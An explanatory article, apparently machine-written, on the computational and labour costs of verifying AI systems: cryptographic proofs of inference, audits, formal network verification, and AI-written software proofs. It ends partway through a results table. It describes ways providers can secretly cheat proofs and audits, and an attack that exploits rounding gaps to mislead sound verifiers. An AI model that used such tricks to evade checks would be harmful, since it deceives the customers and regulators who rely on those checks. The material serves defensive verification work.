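# The computational cost of formal verification and cryptographic proofs for AI systems

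## What is checked, who checks it and how the cost is measured

Verifying an AI system means producing evidence, which someone else can check, that the system has a stated property or carried out a stated computation. Verification gives firmer guarantees than ordinary testing, which only shows how the system behaved on the inputs tried. Sometimes it does so for a system whose owner keeps its internals secret. Verification requires machine time, memory, waiting and skilled labour, and how much of each depends heavily on what is being verified.

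Suppose a bank uses a large language model, a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, to answer customers' questions about overdraft fees and loan terms. The model can also request a transfer through the bank's software. The bank does not own the model. A provider runs it on its own machines, charges by the token, and keeps secret the weights, which are the billions of numbers, fixed in training, that determine what the model writes. At least three different activities could be called "verification" here.

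### Checking a property, an answer or a record

Formal checking is a mathematical proof that a network or program satisfies a stated property for every allowed input. The precise statement of the property is called the specification. The bank might want a proof that no text from the model can make the surrounding software move money without the customer's confirmation. For a network, a specification usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which a function returns its input unchanged, the input lies within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The allowed input 0.99 disproves this property because the output is also 0.99. Testing individual inputs could not prove a true property over the same range, since there are infinitely many numbers between 0.9 and 1.1.

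A cryptographic proof of computation covers a single run of the model. The provider attaches to an answer a short certificate that a particular model produced it from this customer's question, and the bank can check the certificate without repeating the computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) motivates such proofs by noting that a user today cannot tell whether a reply came from the advertised model, from a cheaper one substituted by a routing service, or from an attacker who altered the text in transit. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds other ways for a provider to save money secretly, such as storing the weights at lower precision, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or replaying an old answer to a similar question. Trusted hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it runs, addresses the same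 problem with much less computation, but the bank then has to trust the chip and its maker.

An audit examines recorded computations, usually by re-running or proving a sample of them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests to catch model substitution, overly coarse weights and bills for more tokens than the model used. The bank could not re-run the requests itself because, as Song points out, this requires the weights, the full text including any hidden instructions, and the random seed, none of which the customer of a closed model has. The provider must either give an auditor access or prove the sampled answers cryptographically.

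The bank mostly wants to know that it is getting the model it pays for. Similarly, an outside evaluator who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour cannot confirm that the same model is now serving the public, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish proofs of inference (this model gave this answer) from proofs of testing (this model earned this score on this test set) and proofs of training (this procedure on this data yielded these weights). Of these, a banking regulator who reads an accuracy figure in a filing would find a proof of testing most useful. The regulator might care even more about the formal proof on transfers, since it covers answers the model has not yet given. The page for the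 *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on assurance of AI development, lists formal verification, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs as ways for outsiders to gain assurance without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

States that sign an agreement on AI want broader checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the party being checked may be a company or a government, and the aim is to account for all large-scale use of AI computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers the location of chips, the absence of large training runs on known chips, and the authenticity of model evaluations. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers a coordinated pause on training, under which inspectors could re-run samples or demand cryptographic proofs to establish that monitored chips are used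 only for inference with permitted models. Lui would not rely on this approach alone and notes that it needs separate measures for undeclared computation. Valid proofs about declared inference are not evidence about whether a training run is taking place elsewhere.

Each activity leaves a good deal unproved. The transfer property can hold even if the model gets every question about fees wrong. It may also hold for the full-precision network but fail in deployment. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits differences between the two versions to mislead every sound checking program its authors knew of. A cryptographic proof is just as valid for a false answer as for a true one, and it doesn't show that a large model did the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, warn that a provider can keep a model's architecture and parameter count but choose weights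 that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. An audit doesn't check answers outside the sample, and any error it finds has already reached a customer.

### Prover, verifier and the promises between them

The prover is the party or program that produces a proof, and the verifier is the one that checks it. In the bank's case, the provider is the prover and the bank, or a customer's phone, is the verifier. Peng and colleagues write the claim as f<sub>θ</sub>(x) − ŷ = 0, where x is the question, ŷ the answer and θ the weights. Both sides have x and ŷ, but only the prover has θ. Checking usually takes far less computation than proving, which makes the arrangement worthwhile for a bank that lacks the resources to repeat the computation. Confusingly, in formal checking a "network verifier" is by custom the program that searches for the proof, which is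 the prover's job.

With the formula alone, the provider could pick whatever θ suits it after seeing the question. To prevent this, the provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes data such as weights or records so that nobody can change them unnoticed. It can later "open" the commitment at chosen positions, proving that the numbers it reveals are the ones it fixed. If the provider committed to its weights in January, an answer computed from other weights in March should fail the check.

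Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated tiny probability. Formal checking is meant to rule out false acceptance entirely. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a sound method reports that a property holds only if it does. Cryptographic proofs allow a tiny probability of error. Song's target is 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion, over the whole life of the service and against a provider who may make up to 2<sup>64</sup> attempts to find a lucky challenge. Song's system checks random samples of each computation, and the target applies only to cheating above a certain threshold. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass.

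A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so it would not reveal the model's weights, for example. A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for language models that lacks zero-knowledge and leaves adding it to future work. That might be acceptable if the bank's provider ran a model whose weights anyone can download, but not if the weights were secret.

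"Complete" means different things for network verifiers and cryptographic proof systems. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a network verifier as complete if, given any network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. An incomplete verifier works with estimates that may be too loose, so it can return what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" about a property that is true. A cryptographic proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true claim can get the verifier to accept it.

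When a network verifier fails to reach an answer, an engineer has wasted some computing time and still has an open question, but when a proof system fails on a true claim, an honest provider looks like a cheat. This can happen because AI chips round their arithmetic in ways that many proof systems do not reproduce. Those systems prove an integer version of the model, so the honest provider has no valid proof when that version diverges from the one the chip ran. Song therefore requires that an honest service fail on at most one response in about a million (2<sup>−20</sup>), even when someone writes prompts designed to cause failures. At that limit, a bank that answers a million questions a day could still have about one honest answer a day without a proof.

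### The kinds of cost

"The cost of verification" covers at least seven quantities, which fall on different people. Prover time is the machine time needed to make the proof, and the provider pays for it. Verifier time falls on whoever checks the proof. Pogorelec reports that the verifier in FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic built with outside collaborators, takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads for a request of 1,024 tokens. That delay is negligible for a regulator but long for someone using a chat window. Proof size matters to anyone who must send or store the proofs. FlashProve's proof for that request is almost 19 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the text it certifies.

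Memory differs from the other measures because too little of it stops the work altogether. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step (a small adjustment to an already trained model) for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has. On an 80-gigabyte processor, the proof took five and a half minutes.

The user's delay is separate from prover time because the provider can release the answer before proving it. Song's design generates the proof in the background while the serving system runs as before. The bank's customer waits no longer than usual, but has read the answer, and perhaps acted on it, before any proof exists.

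One-off set-up consists mainly of committing to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), on proofs about training, has the owner commit to the weights once, at publication, and reuse that commitment, while each audit needs new commitments to the intermediate values of the computation. FlashProve's weight commitment takes about 39 minutes and serves roughly 16 million requests, or about 0.15 milliseconds per request. Spread over only a hundred requests, it would take about 23 seconds per request. A provider that updates its model every few hours should therefore account for set-up time, which a provider with a stable model can ignore.

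Benchmarks leave out human labour, which faster chips do little to reduce. FlashProve comes with machine-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Pogorelec notes that someone has to read the formal statements by hand, and the prover itself gets only a conventional review.

A designer can often lower one of these costs by raising another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier prover, takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters and produces a proof of 183 kilobytes. The paper's own protocol commits to the whole run in under 6 milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, some nineteen times the size of zkLLM's. Its security also depends on an assumption about how well the internal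 values of different models can be told apart, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions. Whether the faster protocol is the better choice for the bank depends on how far the bank trusts that assumption.

### Overhead and its baseline

Overhead is the processor time needed to verify a computation divided by the processor time needed to run it, so it depends on how the computation is run. Say a graphics processor takes 2 seconds to answer one request when otherwise idle. Providers usually process many requests together, and the same processor might finish a batch of 40 in 4 seconds, or 0.1 seconds per answer. If a proof takes 10 seconds on that processor, the overhead is 5 against the idle machine and 100 against the busy one. Both figures are correct, but a provider with 100 busy processors that relied on the first and bought 500 more for proving could prove only one answer in twenty.

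FlashProve's overhead ratio per processor is about 72 across Pogorelec's reported runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. A busier server produces more answers per processor, which lowers the processor time per answer. The ratio is divided by that time, so it rises even though the prover has not changed.

Overhead can also fall while proving time rises. Xia and colleagues compare proving time with the time the same step takes in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on the same machine. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured an overhead of 341 times with an input of 1,024 tokens and 249 times with 2,048. Proving time rose from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds, but the plain computation time grew proportionally more, nearly doubling from about 0.10 to 0.19 seconds.

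Comparisons between systems need still more care. *Sable* reports proving 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but attributes part of the gain to a newer graphics processor with 3.5 times as many cores. The two systems also prove different statements, since zkLLM hides the weights and Sable does not.

### How much a fixed budget can prove

With an overhead in hand, the bank's provider can work out how many answers it can afford to prove. Let R be the processor time it spends on answering in a day, H the overhead of proving, and f the share of that work it wants to prove. Proving then takes f × H × R. Suppose the provider is willing to add hardware worth a share b of its serving hardware, which supplies b × R of processor time. The proving has to fit into that, so f × H × R ≤ b × R, and therefore

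f ≤ b / H.

With b = 5% and H = 50, at most 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 of the work can be proved, or one request in a thousand if all requests need the same amount of computation. A bank with a million requests a day could get proofs for at most a thousand of them. With FlashProve's overhead of H = 72, the limit would be one request in 1,440.

The rule favours the provider because it assumes that the proving hardware is never idle and leaves out set-up and labour. H must come from the same baseline as the serving hardware, or the result will be off by the same factor as in the example of the 500 processors. Because f is a share of work, one question about a forty-page loan contract may use up proving capacity that would cover many short questions.

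For a provider to check a fraction f of its answers with a budget b of extra hardware, the same rule requires an overhead of H ≤ b / f. Proving every answer with 5% extra hardware would need H = 0.05, which means each proof takes a twentieth of the computation needed for the answer. A prover that first repeats the whole computation, as most present ones do, has an overhead of at least 1. Re-running answers without cryptography also has an overhead of about 1 if the auditor works as efficiently as the server, so 5% extra hardware is enough to check one answer in twenty. To check more answers, the provider must either add hardware or check only part of each computation.

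## Proving that a neural network behaves well on every input

The specification for a network f is that f(x) satisfies a condition P for every x in the set X of allowed inputs. A counterexample is an allowed input whose output violates P, and anyone can confirm one by running the network once.

Much of the research concerns a property called local robustness. Take a photograph x₀ that the network correctly labels as a stop sign. X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, and P requires the score for "stop sign" to stay above the score for every other label. With c as the correct label, the claim is

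f<sub>c</sub>(x) > f<sub>j</sub>(x) for every j ≠ c and every x with |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>0,i</sub>| ≤ ε for all i.

With ε = 1/255, each value may change by up to one step on the usual brightness scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there are already more than 10<sup>1465</sup> images to consider. Robustness may not be what matters most to the bank, but researchers can generate thousands of robustness claims from any labelled set of images, which is convenient for comparing tools. Each proof covers only small changes to one input, so a new photograph needs a new proof.

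### Undecided units and the number of cases

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, and in many networks then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces z with max(0, z). The ReLU changes nothing if z is positive for every input in X, and always outputs 0 if z is negative for every input in X. A unit is undecided if z is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. Once each undecided unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, finds a counterexample or rules one out. But k undecided units allow up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of settings. Twenty units give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

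No known method avoids this growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly by writing down the on-or-off setting of every unit and running one linear program. But a fast way of always finding a solution would also solve a huge number of other problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm.

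One can show that verifying a neural network is hard by translating a known hard problem, such as 3-SAT, into it. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test networks that encode such formulas. With true as 1 and false as 0, the unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) outputs 1 if this example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Subtracting all the clause units from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The network also accepts inputs like 0.4, so two more units per variable flag any value strictly between 0 and 1, and the specification excludes flagged inputs. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs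 and c + 2v hidden units, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

The worst case is a poor guide to typical networks, though. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units and only five inputs. Checks on these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner often needed about two seconds. The difficulty depends on how many units stay undecided. One benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

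### What the refuted hypothesis had implied

NP-completeness doesn't settle how long the hardest cases must take. For that, theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. This also refuted the "strong" version of the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open and network verification is still NP-complete, but the lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported.

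The translation from 3-SAT shows which verification bounds no longer follow. It is enough to consider formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables, so the number of hidden units is also proportional to the number of variables. A verifier whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially in the number of units would therefore also solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Under the hypothesis this was impossible, so every complete verifier had to take exponential time on some networks. The strong version, which concerns formulas with longer clauses, implied that on some networks with v inputs no verifier could do substantially better than trying all 2<sup>v</sup> corners of the input region.

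The new 3-SAT algorithm is unlikely to make verifiers faster straight away. Applying it would require writing the network's arithmetic as a formula, with variables for the bits of every intermediate result. Two fully connected layers of N units have N² weights between them, so the formula can have far more than N variables. An algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in that larger number can still be slower than checking 2<sup>N</sup> cases.

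### Interval bounds

Practical tools begin by estimating the range of the network's outputs. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, finds a lower and an upper bound for every unit. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends, and a ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. Repeating this layer by layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice and stores two numbers per unit. If the lower bound of f<sub>c</sub> − f<sub>j</sub> is above zero for every j ≠ c, the network is robust. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, but the method has not proved it.

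A tiny network shows why it fails so often. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1), y = h₁ + h₂.

Both sums range from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, leaving y equal to 2x₁ + 1, so the true range is from 1 to 3. The computed range is twice as wide because interval arithmetic assumes h₁ and h₂ can both reach 2 at once, although h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is 0. In a network with many layers, errors like this carry over from one layer to the next and compound.

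One way to get more precise bounds is to change the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites theoretical results showing that, for a given function, there is always a network that closely approximates it and on which interval bounds are precise enough. But constructing that network is likely to take exponential time in the size of the input domain. In practice, developers train networks to have tight bounds, which has its own drawbacks.

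### Linear bounds

CROWN, the best-known form of linear bound propagation, works with formulas instead of the numbers used in interval arithmetic. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with its expression in terms of the previous layer. In the example, y becomes h₁ + h₂, then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1), which simplifies to 2x₁ + 1. The method inserts the input ranges only after this step, and it gets the exact answer, 1 to 3.

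An undecided ReLU has no single linear expression, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. Suppose h₂ is max(0, x₁ − x₂) instead, so that its sum z lies between −1 and 1. The line (z + 1)/2 is never below the ReLU in that range, and the line αz is never above it for any α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line gives

y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

Interval arithmetic gives 3 here, and the true maximum is 2.

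The backward pass carries one row of coefficients for every quantity it bounds, so bounding ten output scores takes little computation. But the two lines around an undecided unit depend on that unit's own range, and finding a tight range also takes a backward pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual order, which starts with intervals to find the undecided units, then runs a backward pass for each layer that has some, and ends with a pass from the output. In a fully connected network with L layers of n units, nearly all undecided, this takes on the order of L²n³ operations, while running the network takes about Ln². The ratio is roughly L × n, or 1,750 for a modest network of seven layers with 250 units each.

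Memory can run out first. If a layer has 10,000 undecided units and the layer before it has 10,000 units, the coefficients fill a table of 100 million numbers, which takes 400 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The lower and upper bounds need one table each. A tool can process the table in pieces or split it across several graphics processors. It can also replace the intermediate passes with interval bounds, which saves most of the computation but loosens the final bounds.

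α-CROWN uses more computation to get tighter bounds. It adjusts α, the slopes of the lower lines, by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, and repeats the full backward pass at every step. Twenty steps therefore require at least twenty passes. On the competition problems it supports, LeCates and Wu's C++ implementation gets bounds at least as tight as those of the standard Python library, in less total running time. Like the other leading tools, it computes in floating-point arithmetic, and its guarantee ignores rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploited this kind of gap between the mathematical network and the deployed one.

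### Branch and bound

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 2.2 in the second example. The property is true, but the linear bound of 2.5 is too weak to prove it. Branch and bound splits the undecided unit into its two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. Both cases satisfy the property, so one split completes the proof.

The tool generally keeps a list of open cases. It takes a case, computes bounds, and crosses the case off if the bounds prove the property. If they don't, it looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the case again. With exact arithmetic, this always terminates for ReLU networks, because a case with no undecided units is linear, but k undecided units may require up to 2<sup>k</sup> cases. The tool can instead split the input region by halving the range of one input, which is effective with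 five inputs and nearly useless with 150,000. PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, splits the input region on smaller networks and ReLU units on larger ones.

The total time is the number of cases multiplied by the time to bound one, and every open case needs memory for its splits and bounds. Graphics processors help because they can bound many cases at once. Reducing the number of cases helps more, because ten further levels of splitting multiply the work by about a thousand if no case closes early. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning team found a way to discard the part of a case already proved. This method cut the running time by more than half on one class of control engineering problems.

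### How far the tools get: VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition provides the best measurements of these methods, since the organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a mid-range graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of its own memory. The other three used 64 cores and no graphics processor. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits totalled 132 hours, an average of about 141 seconds per instance. The networks had between roughly a hundred and 138 million parameters.

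The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, both described above. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without splitting, solved 46%. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. Where the time limit varies between instances of a benchmark, the table gives the average.

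| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
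| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The 94% figure depends heavily on the choice of instances. Almost a third involve the tiny sentence classifiers, and without these the winner's share falls to 91%. But the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude every instance that plain CROWN could prove, so those results understate what the tools can do on a random image.

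A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every instance on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties let only a single pixel change. It failed on more than a third of the instances on vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Of the 209 instances it didn't solve, 77 involve the vision transformers, 40 CIFAR-100, 28 CORA and 23 Tiny ImageNet. Another 22 come from a benchmark of networks whose developers trained them to be provably robust.

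The proposer of that last group tried to verify a whole test set before the competition, running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, using almost 35 days of machine time without an answer. Training for provability also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most accurate of the six networks at ε = 2/255 labelled 85% of the test images correctly, but the verifier certified only 60% as both correct and robust. A narrower network labelled 84% correctly, and the verifier certified 66%. The wider network had more than twice as many timeouts, so some of its uncertified images may well be robust.

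One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances. If correct, this would be a big advance over the winner's 123, but there is reason to doubt it. ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. False proofs are also hard to detect on the vision transformer benchmark, because its designers excluded images for which they could find a counterexample.

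Wrong answers are a wider problem. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. A tool usually reports that a property holds without giving a proof that another program could check, so its user has to trust the code. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a result can check it only by repeating the search or running a different tool, without the quick check that a cryptographic proof system provides.

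The results are hard to compare with those from 2025. The choice of machines was the same, but the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and the number of ranked tools rose from seven to thirteen. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the increase partly reflects the larger set of problems, which now includes the vision transformers and VGG-16 from the previous year's secondary track. Comparing scores doesn't solve this, because the organisers scale them to the best tool on each benchmark.

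The organisers also changed the rules for counterexamples. In 2025 they discovered that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues report that accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a millionth raised one tool's count of wrong answers from 55 to 437. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly to count against another tool's proof.

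Perhaps the clearest change is that writing a verifier now takes less labour. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write Vibecheck over two months. It came second with 3,108 instances solved, ahead of tools that had been developed for years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which have two operations that are especially hard to verify. Attention layers multiply vectors from different tokens to get scores, and softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When both factors in a product can vary, the product isn't linear, and no finite number of splits can make it linear. Branch and bound can keep narrowing the error, but it is no longer guaranteed to finish.

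Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, get further by describing the possible values with polynomials, which represent products exactly, and by requiring the attention weights to add up to 1. For deeper layers, they approximate all the preceding layers with one linear function and add an allowance for the error. Most of their checks test whether an attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, keeps giving the most weight to the same token, and two test whether the final output stays the same. The allowed inputs change each number in the vectors that represent the tokens by at most a small amount, ε.

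| Model | Parameters | What must stay the same | ε | Share certified | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transformer | 1,218 | Attention target, first layer | 0.02 | 85% | under 0.1 s |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Attention target, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 0.7 s |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Positive or negative label of a review | 0.002 | 95% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Attention target, first layer | 0.001 | 70% | about 5 s |
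| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Attention target, second layer | 0.001 | 48% | about 22 s |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | about 18 s |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Attention target, second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | about 2,700 s |

GPT-2 medium has not quite three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but a second-layer check takes more than a hundred times as long, even though the allowed change is half as large. Attacks on GPT-2 medium failed to shift the attention target in 91% of cases, so the property may hold in many of the uncertified cases. Plain linear bounds do very badly on the second layer of GPT-2 small, where CROWN certifies 0.2% of cases while even intervals certify 27%.

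In the next-token result, the certified share drops from 90% to 40% when the comparison includes the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At 18 seconds a token, checking a 200-token answer would take an hour. The results beyond the first layer also depend on an error allowance that the researchers estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, but a sample can miss the worst case, so these results are not proofs for every allowed input.

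The small input region is a bigger limitation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. If so, the region contains no actual prompt except the original, and the proof wouldn't apply if a customer wrote "charge" instead of "fee". For the first layer of BERT-tiny, they also tried a much larger region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. The certified share for the attention target then fell to 57% or less, depending on the head and the sentence.

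Another approach replaces part of the model with something simpler. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one GPT-2 mechanism involving quotation marks with a short symbolic program. A solver can then prove several properties of the resulting circuit over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, including that it computes the same function as the program. The proof applies to the altered model, not the original GPT-2.

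### Every prompt up to a given length

The bank's customers can type anything, so the natural set X would be all prompts up to some length n. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about V<sup>n</sup> of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier which can only send prompts and read answers must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole set. If it skips even one prompt, the model could misbehave on that prompt alone, and the verifier would have seen the same answers as from a model that always behaves well. For GPT-2's vocabulary and prompts of just ten tokens, that means about 10<sup>47</sup> queries, which is too many for faster hardware to help.

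The argument applies only to verifiers that don't look inside the model. A verifier with access to the weights can check many prompts together if the set has some structure, such as all texts matching a pattern. Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads each token. Verification methods already exist for these automata. But the conversion needs the model's output on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. If that length is two tokens, a table of these outputs for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> entries. The method is therefore more plausible for models with small vocabularies than for a commercial language model.

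A bank could get a useful guarantee today by verifying a network smaller than its language model. The safeNLP networks in the competition classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and their designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. Each property requires the network to give the same label to every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties in at most 20 seconds each, finding counterexamples to 662 and proving the rest. A similar filter could recognise requests to move money. The proof would not cover the separate, unverified language model that turns the customer's sentence into 30 numbers for the filter, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

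## Proving the software around a model correct

None of these methods can handle the bank's language model, but much of the system around it is ordinary code. The provider's serving software batches requests and returns each answer to the right customer. An access-control program determines which of the model's requests reach the bank's accounts. A cryptographic library protects the connection, and a sandbox confines any code the model writes and runs. Engineers can prove properties of these programs without knowing anything about the model, because they can treat its output as arbitrary text.

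Suppose the model sends the access-control program a list of transfers. The program works through the list and carries out a transfer only if it finds the customer's confirmation. The specification is that, for every possible list, each transfer carried out had a confirmation. To prove this, an engineer uses an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step. Here the invariant is "every transfer carried out so far had a confirmation". It is true at the start, before any transfers. If it is true after i items, it is true after i + 1, because the program either skips the next item or finds a confirmation first. It therefore holds for lists of any length, whatever the model wrote. The proof assumes that the model can't forge confirmations, which would need a separate proof about the code that stores them.

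Proving software correct requires writing a specification, finding a proof, checking it by machine, and repairing it when the code changes. The resources needed for these four tasks have changed in very different ways over the past two years.

### Proofs by hand

The usual historical benchmark for verification effort is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart from one another). Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, or about two lines of verified C per person per working day. If effort grew only in proportion to length, verifying 100,000 lines of model-serving software would take about 230 person-years.

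Other projects needed less proof per line, but still too much for verifying ordinary software to be practical. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, at eight times the length of the compiler. The labour also led researchers to omit features. Falda's *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) surveys proofs about consensus protocols, which keep copies of data consistent across several machines. One proof took 3.7 person-years. Another took about two, and its first version excluded features that any production system needs, such as changing which machines take part.

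### Proofs written by language models

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A model's mistake then wastes only some computing time.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. The paper's system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent in a loop with Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. In Verus, each function has a contract that states what it requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output. Verus turns the code and contracts into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. When the solver fails, someone has to supply intermediate facts to guide it.

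People gave CryptoProver the contracts of the library's public functions, a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts, and the order for working through the modules. The agent wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs without changing the executable code. The researchers also ran the same model without CryptoProver's tools and checks, and applied CryptoProver to a second library, which implements the ChaCha20 cipher.

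| Task | Model | Time | Model fees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519-dalek | Claude Fable 5 | 11.4 hours | $467 | Fully verified |
| Curve25519-dalek | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3 hours | $857 | Fully verified |
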